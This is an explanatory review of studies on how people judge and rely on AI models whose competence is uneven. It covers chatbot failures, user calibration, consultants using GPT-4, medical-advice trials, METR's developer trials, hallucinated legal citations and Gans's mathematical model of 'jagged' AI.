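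The researchers found pairs of real Dewey failures like these, which parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable. They showed one group of current or expecting parents the more reasonable failures and another group the stranger ones. People's estimates of Dewey's performance fell 80% more after the strange failures, and their trust fell 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw strange failures chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of links to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Few people in either group went on to use Dewey, about 6 of 454 after strange failures and about 15 of 451 after reasonable ones.

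Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people read too much into strange mistakes, since the chatbot Dewey made them despite being good overall. The reaction also seems misplaced because strange mistakes are easy to notice. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food will see the error at once. A wrong answer that looks reasonable is easier to act on, so it can do more harm even though it reduces trust in the chatbot less.

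People may judge an AI more by whether it makes a mistake than by how strange the mistake is. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to spot people near railway tracks. Its rating fell by about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and by only about 12 points more when it missed someone a human could easily see.

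### Judging an answer after reading it

Besides considering a model's past performance, a user who has an answer in front of them can look at its wording and reasoning and compare it with what they know. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how much this helps. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

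The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users normally don't see. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true". Each cell below gives the calibration error in percentage points (lower is better), then the AUROC (higher is better). The last column comes from a later experiment with reworded explanations.

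| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, reworded explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 10.4; 0.75 | 26.4; 0.59 | 15.0; 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 15.4; 0.75 | 29.1; 0.60 | 22.5; 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 14.1; 0.78 | 16.5; 0.59 | 11.1; 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people's confidence tracked accuracy less closely than the model's own confidence did in all three cases. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

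The calibration figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a roughly even spread of model confidence, so they included far more low-confidence answers than a user would normally see. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those used in the experiment. Someone who expected it to be right 80% of the time would have been nearly right about the large sample but overconfident in the experiment.

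That can't explain the low AUROC, though. Participants' estimates scored about 0.6, only slightly better than chance, while the models' own confidence scored about 0.75. The models' confidence therefore contained information that could have helped users, but the explanations didn't convey it.

### Longer explanations and plainer warnings

In the later experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations in three lengths and with three levels of stated confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the same answers but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest kind, which had about nine words, a difference that could easily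 be chance.

This is a problem for anyone who checks a model by asking it to explain itself. In the economics study described earlier, models gave complete explanations almost as often when an irrelevant passage made them less accurate as they did without it. A long explanation may still help a reader who can follow each step and find the faulty one, but most of these participants knew too little about the subjects to do that.

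People were least confident when an explanation began "I am not sure", more confident when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the wording always matched the model's own confidence. To estimate this, they went back through the existing judgements and kept only those where the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and "sure" when it was above 75%.

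The last column of the table above shows that people became better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. On the trivia questions, their calibration error was lower than the model's. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, so the figures probably overstate the improvement slightly. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.65 and the calibration error was 20.3 points, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

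Better judgement did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they agreed with it. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped them recognize doubtful answers, but they didn't have better answers to replace them with. Outside an experiment, a user could look the answer up or ask an expert, so a warning might be more useful.

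Participants who thought they knew a subject were no better at judging the model's answers on it. For GPT-3.5, those who rated their expertise above 50% had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, and the two groups had almost the same calibration error. This is weak evidence about real experts, because the ratings were people's own guesses about how well they would do on similar questions.

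### Which mistakes can people learn to expect?

Practice should help if a model's mistakes follow a pattern. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game about finding defective objects on an assembly line. A simulated AI called Marvin gave a recommendation for each object. Players could accept it, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that supplied the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting paid off on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Players had no way to tell for themselves whether an object was defective, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

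In one version of the game, Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. One player first learned to distrust Marvin's answers on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and began to distrust those answers too. After another loss on a small red circle, she realised that colour was irrelevant and made no more mistakes. On average, players came closer to the best possible strategy as the game went on.

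Players did worse when Marvin's mistakes followed two rules instead of one, such as when he was wrong about both red squares and small circles, and when the objects had more features to keep track of. Randomness also made learning harder. If Marvin was wrong about most of the objects that fitted the rule but never about the others, players still improved. If he was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share of players making the best choice stayed near 50%.

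The payoffs may partly explain that last result. When Marvin was right 85% of the time, accepting his advice earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. A single error would wipe out the expected gains of 16 rounds, so players had little reason to find out where he was fairly reliable. Each group also had only 25 people, and Bansal and colleagues left out the lowest-scoring quarter, which probably made people look like better learners than they were.

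Even so, the game was far easier than learning the limits of a chatbot. An object had a few visible features, while requests to a chatbot can differ in any number of ways. Players found out after every round whether they had chosen well, but chatbot users often never find out. General-purpose models also fail unpredictably, so no simple rule separates their failures from their successes. GPT-5, for example, gave different answers to the same car-wash question on different runs. The comparison is an inference, because Bansal and colleagues didn't test a chatbot, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI mistakes.

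### Does experience help?

Dreyfuss and Raux gave people more realistic practice. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a mathematics question, chose whether to give it to a person or to an AI, and then learned whether the answer was right. Half the questions were easy for people and half were hard. People got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each kind right. The best policy was therefore to give people the easy questions and the AI the hard ones. At the end, participants chose a person or the AI to answer ten more questions of each kind.

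Projection makes this policy hard to find. Someone who sees the AI do much better on the hard questions will assume it is better at the easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux expected a less human-like AI to weaken that assumption, so they gave one group an AI with a name and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They called the other group's AI a "black box" and removed all human references.

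| Final choice | Human-like AI | "Black box" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI for both kinds of question | 34% | 15% |
| People for easy questions, AI for hard ones | 55% | 73% |

More than half of each group found the best policy, so feedback evidently helped many people learn an unfamiliar pattern. Those who missed it didn't lose much, because splitting the last 20 questions would give an average of 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 for using the AI throughout. The difference on easy questions was also hard to see, because 78% and 66% accuracy can look much the same after a few dozen tries. These points can't explain why the two groups differed, but each had fewer than 60 people, and the "black box" may have made people trust the AI less in general.

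Human-like design doesn't always have a measurable effect on how well people use an AI's advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave participants advice from three AIs, presented either in a standard form or with faces, names and a conversational tone. The accuracy of participants' decisions did not differ significantly between the two forms on any of three tasks. Each task had only about 30 people in the human-like condition, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also measured how well people used advice on a single task, not whether they learned to divide different tasks between people and an AI.

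An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), gives less reason to think practice helps. People expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't, and they never formed a complete picture of its strengths and weaknesses.

None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary chatbot use or compared people who had taken an AI course with people who hadn't, so they don't show how much experience or AI literacy improves users' calibration. Experience probably helps most with tasks that people repeat often and can check, such as programming, where they can run the model's code, and much less with occasional questions whose answers they never verify.

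What people do learn about a model can also go out of date. In related work with the same game, Bansal and colleagues found that replacing an AI with a more accurate version could make people perform worse, because the new version made mistakes where they had learned to trust the old one.

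## What happens when people rely on a model beyond its limits?

A wrong idea of what a model can do causes harm when someone acts on it. Several experiments have measured this harm by comparing the work of people who were given a model with the work of people who weren't. The best known is the study of management consultants that introduced the term "jagged frontier."

### Consultants with and without GPT-4

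For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consulting staff. Each consultant first did a task without AI, to measure how well they worked on their own. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue without AI, with GPT-4 (the version available at the end of April 2023), or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents giving an overview of how to prompt it. The consultants had reason to try hard because their results could affect their bonuses.

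Half of the participants, 385 people, had to invent a shoe for a neglected market. They worked through 18 tasks, such as listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had tried the tasks on GPT-4 beforehand and knew it handled them well.

| Shoe tasks | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
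| Time to reach the last task | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |

Taken together, the two AI groups completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Business school students marked the work for quality. Design students with experience in footwear marked it again and found slightly larger gains, so the gains weren't just due to the first markers' lack of expertise.

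Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that the weaker half of the consultants improved by 31% with AI and the stronger half by 11%. These figures seem to measure each group's improvement from its first task. Some people do badly on a first task through bad luck and would do better on the next one anyway, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much more the weaker half gained.

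The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet of figures, along with notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and both sources.

| Brand case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
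| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Consultants with AI were right 19 percentage points less often than those without it. The abstract words this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is about 23%. The AI group given an overview of prompting did worst. The gap between the two AI groups could be chance, but there is no sign that the overview protected anyone.

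"Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier," a Harvard Business School working paper, attributes the consultants' errors to over-reliance on GPT-4's output. The groups that finished sooner were also wrong more often, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because GPT-4 would have saved the consultants some writing time whether or not they trusted its analysis. Most of the consultants who used GPT-4 still gave the right recommendation, so many of them must have corrected its conclusion or never adopted it.

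BCG consultants and business students rated the recommendations for coherence without knowing which one was right. Without AI, right recommendations averaged 6.0 and wrong ones 5.3. Access to GPT-4 raised the ratings of wrong recommendations by about 1.4 to 1.8 points, to around 7, so wrong recommendations written with AI tended to be rated more coherent than right ones written without it. The exact gap is uncertain because only about 20 people in the group without AI got the case wrong. But a manager who received these recommendations without seeing the conversations with GPT-4 would have had no reason to pick out the wrong ones.

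The fall in accuracy comes from a single case, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues revised several times until they were satisfied that GPT-4 would fail it without substantial human guidance. The result shows that access to a model can make skilled people worse at work they know well. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody sampled firms' real tasks to see how many resemble the brand case.

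The experiment also didn't test whether consultants could find the frontier. Each person worked on only one side of it, so nobody had to decide which tasks in a mixed set to give GPT-4 and which to do themselves. Consultants with access to the tool could have ignored it, but 97.6% of them used it at least once. A current model may well solve the brand case, so finding out whether consultants have become more careful would require a new experiment with a case that current models get wrong.

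### Medical advice that didn't get through

GPT-4 failed at the brand case itself. In a later study of medical advice, run between August and October 2024, the models usually had the knowledge people needed, but people who used them still did badly (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, a student suddenly develops a severe headache while out with friends. The 1,298 participants, all UK residents, imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios. They named the medical conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

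When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which implies that somewhat under half of its answers included a relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out where the right answers went missing:

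| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Out of 100 cases, the models could have named a relevant condition in about 95. They named one during the conversation in about 69, and participants included it in their final answers in roughly 34 or fewer, so more cases were lost after the model made a correct suggestion than before.

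Participants had trouble telling which suggestions to keep. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate the second loss. An answer counted as a success if it included at least one relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to succeed, and participants listed fewer conditions than the models did. But shorter lists can't explain why the participants' choices were barely more accurate than the models' suggestions.

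Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to see how they went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which led the model to give narrow answers. One participant, asked to justify a choice, said the AI "seemed pretty confident".

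The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK.

The study shows failures of both interaction and competence, in different proportions for its two questions. The models nearly always named a relevant condition when they had the full scenario, so most failures on that question arose in the interaction between the person and the model. But even with the full scenario, the models chose the right next step in only 56.3% of cases, so better communication alone could not have made that advice reliable. Participants using the models chose the right step in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as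 the control group.

The line between the two kinds of failure depends on what we count as the task. The models were well within their limits if the task is to diagnose a complete written case. But patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. If the task is to advise a worried person who has mentioned half the symptoms, it includes finding out the other half, and a model that doesn't try to is failing at the task. Users can't tell from a high exam score which of these tasks the exam measured.

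Two common ways of testing models would have missed the problem. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions that matched the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each scenario did not predict where real people would struggle.

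The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully or read the answer more carefully, or might be too frightened to do either. The models are also old. Newer ones probably know more medicine, but a lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle to naming the conditions. They would help more if they asked better questions and made clearer which of their suggestions mattered most.

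### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programmers can run their code, so they often find out quickly when a model has made a mistake. They have more trouble telling whether using the model was worth their time. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has tried to measure this twice (METR, 2026). In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, most of which they expected to finish in an hour or two. METR then randomly chose, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI.

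Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, though the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been slight. Yet they thought AI had sped them up, as Bowley (2026) recounts in *METR's developer productivity research*. METR (2025) suspected that the slowdown might not hold generally, but considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion.

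Developers can easily overestimate how much time AI saves them, because in almost all everyday work they never see how long the same task would have taken without it. They may also notice how quickly the model wrote a page of code and give less weight to the minutes spent explaining the task, waiting and fixing the result, though this is a guess.

The trial shows that someone's impression of having worked faster is poor evidence that a task suited the model. It doesn't show that the work was beyond the models' abilities. Unlike in the consultants' experiment, nobody chose tasks the models would fail. The 19% is an average over ordinary work, and AI may have saved time on some tasks and wasted it on others.

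A second experiment began in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. Bowley warns against reading the first figure as proof of an 18% productivity gain, and METR itself calls the data an unreliable signal.

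Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part in the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer avoided submitting problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

For example, suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it and two hours with it. The whole list takes 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the long task, the experiment will find no saving. METR therefore thinks the new estimates are probably too low, and that AI was more likely to speed developers up in early 2026 than a year before, though the data are not enough to determine how much more.

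The follow-up doesn't overturn the earlier finding about developers' beliefs. Some developers now report very large gains, and they may be right, but the first trial showed that such reports can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hurts.

### When people choose what to delegate

When these developers held back some tasks, they were also deciding which work they wanted to give to AI. Nobody could check whether they had chosen well, because the tasks they held back never entered the experiment. Few studies have tested this choice directly. In one that did, the mathematics game by Dreyfuss and Raux described earlier, more than half the participants learned to give the AI the right kind of question.

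Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied something closer to a general-purpose model in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants used one AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The AI was simulated, with prepared answers and a fixed accuracy for each kind of task. In each of 7,200 trials, a participant either accepted its output or acted alone.

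Participants delegated mainly according to how accurate they believed the AI to be. When they moved to a new kind of task, they partly kept their earlier beliefs, even though the AI's accuracy had changed. They also adjusted their beliefs after new results only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, so someone could keep delegating after seeing enough mistakes to justify stopping.

For example, suppose a person would be right 72% of the time working alone and believes an AI is right 80% of the time. The AI then gets six of the next ten answers right. If the person's starting belief counts as eight right answers out of ten, Bayes' rule gives 14 right out of 20, or 70%, and the person should take over. Someone who lowers their estimate by only half as much ends up at 75% and keeps delegating.

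The role of people's confidence in their own ability is less clear. The paper's abstract reports that more confident participants relied on the AI less, even when their beliefs about it were the same, but its introduction says that self-confidence did not predict delegation once the analysis accounted for those beliefs.

People may also choose tasks by what would happen if the AI got them wrong. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's behalf, for five everyday tasks. They often tolerated imperfect output, but not unauthorized actions that they couldn't undo or that other people would see. Choosing tasks this way can limit the damage even when users don't know where the agent's competence ends. It protects them less when the output is text, because a wrong answer can look harmless until someone relies on it.

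None of these experiments let people freely choose which of their own tasks to give the model and then measured whether they chose the ones it did well. That would be the most direct test of whether people can work around hidden limits.

### Invented cases in court

Outside experiments, invented legal citations are the best-documented result of relying on a model too much. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers first stood by them and submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them $5,000.

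The details come from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions that deal with material that AI invented. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started it in April 2025 to find out how serious the problem was. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

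We can't infer from the total, or from Charlotin's reaction to it, how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI, and the database counts only some of the ones that contain invented material. It mostly includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so it misses false citations that went unnoticed or that a court addressed without mentioning AI.

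The number of recorded cases is roughly

N × p × d

where N is the number of AI-assisted filings, p is the share that contain invented material, and d is the chance that a court addresses it in a decision that Charlotin then finds. If N is 200,000, p is 2% and d is 50%, the result is 2,000 cases. It is also 2,000 if N is ten million, p is 0.1% and d is 20%. The failure rate is twenty times higher in the first case than in the second, but the database would look the same.

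Trends are hard to read for the same reason. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes the cases as still growing and cites a tracker with 2,203 of them, 1,264 from 2026 alone. But a running total rises even when new cases become less frequent. Robert reports that new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117, with more than a month left.

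Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. The rising use of AI in law partly supports him. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If N rose while the number of cases fell, then p or d must have fallen. Models may have invented fewer citations, or lawyers may have caught more of them before filing. But courts may also have become less inclined to write about invented citations, and recent figures could still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

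In a controlled test, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models 92 requests to draft legal documents and measured what percentage of their citations were invented. GPT-5.1 had a significantly higher rate than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The researchers could calculate a failure rate because they knew how many citations each model had produced. The result applies to those models and requests, and is only weak evidence about later models or legal products that look up real cases before they answer.

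The database doesn't show who makes the most mistakes either. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate collection, described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). People representing themselves account for 64% of its entries and lawyers for 18%. Lee warns that these figures don't establish which group errs more often, because they also depend on how much each group uses AI and how likely a court is to notice the errors.

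Comparing models is even harder because 466 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers don't identify the tool. About 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mention Claude, but that difference could reflect how many lawyers use each one.

Scientific papers are easier to study because researchers can check every reference in a large collection, including those nobody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) did this and found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. In most of the affected papers, only a modest proportion of the references were invented, so a few careless authors can't account for the rise.

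Even that share isn't a failure rate for the models, since some authors used no AI and others removed false references before publishing. A court could produce a similar figure by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. That figure would measure how often invented cases reach a judge, but not how often lawyers catch them first.

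## Why can a model that is good on average be a bad bet on a given task?

The court database can't supply an exact failure rate, and even an exact rate would be an average over many tasks. The risk on a user's particular task may be far from that average. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models mathematically how this affects someone deciding whether to use AI. The paper is theoretical, so its numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't measure any product.

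Gans starts with a bridge. The pylons are the things an AI model knows, and the planks between them are its guesses, which sag more on longer spans. Suppose the spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. An engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 20% of the crossing on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

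Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A randomly chosen spot is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one, because long intervals take up more room. A walker who tolerates an average of up to 6 metres would accept this bridge based on the engineer's figure, but should refuse to cross it.

### From the bridge to a formula

In the full model, every possible task is a point on a line, and the farther apart two tasks are, the more their answers can differ. The correct answers follow Brownian motion, a standard model of random wandering. The AI has the right answer at certain points scattered at random along the line. For a task between two of these points, it draws a straight line between their answers, which gives the best estimate possible with that information.

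If a gap has length X and the task lies at distance d from one end, the expected squared error is

d × (X − d) / X

This error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it reaches X/4, and its average over the gap is X/6. A gap four times as long therefore has four times the average error and also takes up four times as much of the line.

Let L be the density of known points, so that the average gap is 1/L. From a randomly chosen task, the nearest known point is on average 1/L away in each direction, so the task lies in a gap that averages 2/L. Dividing by 6 gives

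average error = 1/(3L)

Anyone who averaged over gaps instead of tasks would get 1/(6L), half the true figure.

Gans sets the value of using the AI at 1 − error/q and the value of not using it at 0. The user's tolerance, q, is the squared error at which the two options are equally good. It is low when mistakes have serious consequences and higher when they are easy to find and fix.

A user who can't see where the gaps are has to use the AI for every task or for none. Gans calls this blind adoption. It pays only if the average error is within the tolerance:

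q ≥ 1/(3L)

He combines the two quantities in an index, R = 3Lq, which is the tolerance divided by the average error. Blind use is worth 1 − 1/R per task, so it breaks even at R = 1.

### What seeing the gaps is worth

A user who could see the expected error on each task would use the AI only where that error was below q. The table applies Gans's formulas to four values of R, though the arithmetic isn't his. Each row has twice as many known points as the one above it, with the same tolerance.

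| R | Value of blind use | Value if the user sees each task's expected error | Tasks beyond the tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | +0.26 | 50% |
| 1.5 | +0.33 | +0.46 | 22% |
| 3 | +0.67 | +0.68 | 4% |
| 6 | +0.83 | +0.83 | 0.1% |

At R = 0.75, a blind user is right to refuse, even though the AI would do well enough on half of their tasks. Refusing avoids the loss of 0.33 but gives up the 0.26 that a better-informed user would gain. At R = 1.5, using the AI for everything helps on average, but the user would be better off without it on 22% of tasks.

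Knowing which tasks a model handles well helps most at the break-even point, R = 1, compared with the best a user can do without that knowledge. There, blind use is worth nothing, while selective use is worth about 0.34. The advantage is smaller when the model is very poor, because there are few good tasks to find, or very good, because most tasks are already safe to give it.

Users who can see the gaps in a model's competence gain a little from every improvement, while users who can't see them gain nothing until R passes 1, because they don't use the model before then.

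A misleading benchmark can make a blind user adopt too early. Suppose a manager at R = 0.75 relies on a benchmark that counts every gap once, whatever its length. The manager will estimate the error at half its true size and expect a gain of 0.33 per task. The staff, whose tasks fall all along the line, will lose 0.33 per task. Gans predicts that organisations will often adopt AI because of good benchmark scores and then find that their workers are disappointed.

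So far, harm has been proportional to the size of the error. Gans also considers users for whom large errors are disproportionately harmful, and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the error. These users can disagree about which of two models is better.

Suppose Model A makes no error on nine tasks in ten and an error of 10 on the tenth, while Model B makes an error of 1.2 on every task. Model A has the lower average error, 1. If the extra penalty is 0.1 × (error/q)², a user with a tolerance of 10 gets 0.89 from Model A and 0.88 from Model B. A user with a tolerance of 2 gets 0.25 from Model A and 0.36 from Model B. The first user is therefore better off with Model A and the second with Model B, even though both know the average errors.

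### Why a larger model can stay just as uneven

Developers improve models by scaling, which means using more data, computing power and engineering effort. Gans represents this as an increase in L. New known points can only split existing gaps, so the expected error on each task falls or stays the same.

The gaps also keep the same proportions. If the builders double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. The walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer spans, and the average span they experience is 3.4 metres, still 1.36 times the engineer's average of 2.5.

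Gans measures this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, C, which is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their average. The general formula for the average error is

(1 + C²)/(6L)

Evenly spaced points have a C of 0. The bridge has a C of 0.6, which gives the factor of 1.36. Points scattered at random have a C of 1 at any density, so the factor stays at 2.

Gans says this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve. But a constant C doesn't mean failures stay common. In the table, doubling the number of known points three times cuts the share of tasks beyond the tolerance from 50% to 0.1%. For failures to stay common, users would have to become less tolerant as models improved, perhaps because they trusted them with more serious work. That may well happen, but the model doesn't include it.

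The constant C also depends on new knowledge arriving at random. Suppose the builders of the original bridge can add one pylon to each pair of spans. The engineer's average falls to 3.3 metres whether they put it in the middle of the short span or the long one. But the walker's experienced average is 6.6 metres if the pylon goes in the short span and 3.6 if it goes in the long one. Developers can therefore make a model more even by finding its worst gaps and training for them, though a benchmark that counts every gap once would score this no higher than training for smaller gaps.

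So Gans shows that scaling would leave models as jagged as before if their knowledge grew evenly at random, but not that this happens in real models. The evidence on how their knowledge actually grows is indirect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer generations of models solved more tasks on each of six benchmarks. On four of them, the gains leaned towards harder tasks, with statistical significance on three. But the tasks a new model is first to solve are always ones that older models failed, so this pattern could appear whether unevenness was growing, shrinking or staying the same.

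Reasoning before answering might reduce unevenness more than scaling does. Gans treats it as an extra, imperfect piece of evidence about the task at hand. If e is the error without reasoning and s is the error of the new evidence on its own, combining them gives an error of

e × s / (e + s)

With s = 1, an error of 0.1 falls only to 0.09, while an error of 9 falls to 0.9, so the larger error goes from 90 times the smaller one to about ten times. Gans also assumes here that reasoning cuts larger errors by a greater percentage, and notes that if it cut every error by the same percentage, the relative unevenness would not change.

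### Why learning the map is slow

Users could still try to find the gaps through experience. Gans imagines a user who tests the model on one task after another and assumes that similar tasks have similar error rates. Each test gives a noisy reading of the model's error at one point and some information about its neighbours. The user always chooses the task they are least sure about. After n tests, the remaining uncertainty about the least familiar task is at most

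4 × s × G / (n − n₀)

Here s is the noise in each test, G is the most that n tests could reveal about the map, and n₀ is the number of tests needed to reduce the uncertainty to the level of the noise.

G grows faster when tasks can differ in more ways, because testing one task teaches us little about most others. Under one of the assumptions Gans considers, halving this limit takes about four times as many tests if tasks differ in two ways and about 64 times as many if they differ in ten. These figures are calculated from his growth rates for a moderately smooth map and leave out minor factors. The pattern fits the assembly-line game described earlier, in which players did worse when the objects had more features to track.

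Gans's formula sets an upper limit on uncertainty. It guarantees that a systematic tester will learn at least this fast, but they could learn faster, so the result isn't really "a speed limit on mastery", as Gans calls it. The result also assumes a user who tests risky tasks on purpose and always finds out how well the model did. Ordinary users rarely do either, which is a stronger reason to expect them to learn slowly.

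### The abstention trap

Some users learn nothing about certain tasks because they never try them. Gans describes a cautious user who gives the AI a task only if

estimated error + k × uncertainty ≤ q

where k sets how cautious the user is. Suppose q is 1 and k is 2. On a familiar task, the user estimates an error of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1. The total is 0.7, so they use the AI. On an unfamiliar task, they estimate the same error with an uncertainty of 0.6. The total is 1.7, so they do the task themselves.

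Suppose an update cuts the true error on the unfamiliar task to 0.1. The user would now benefit from using the AI for that task, but they get feedback only on tasks they give it, so their total stays at 1.7 and they keep abstaining. Gans calls this the abstention trap. He proves that if an improvement is entirely on tasks that a user can't learn about from their experience, it makes no difference to that user until they try something new.

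Mathematics is a likely example. Someone who caught a chatbot making elementary mistakes in 2023 and stopped asking it for calculations would not have learned from their own use how much models have improved since. Trusting a model too much is somewhat easier to correct, because the user has a chance to notice its mistakes.

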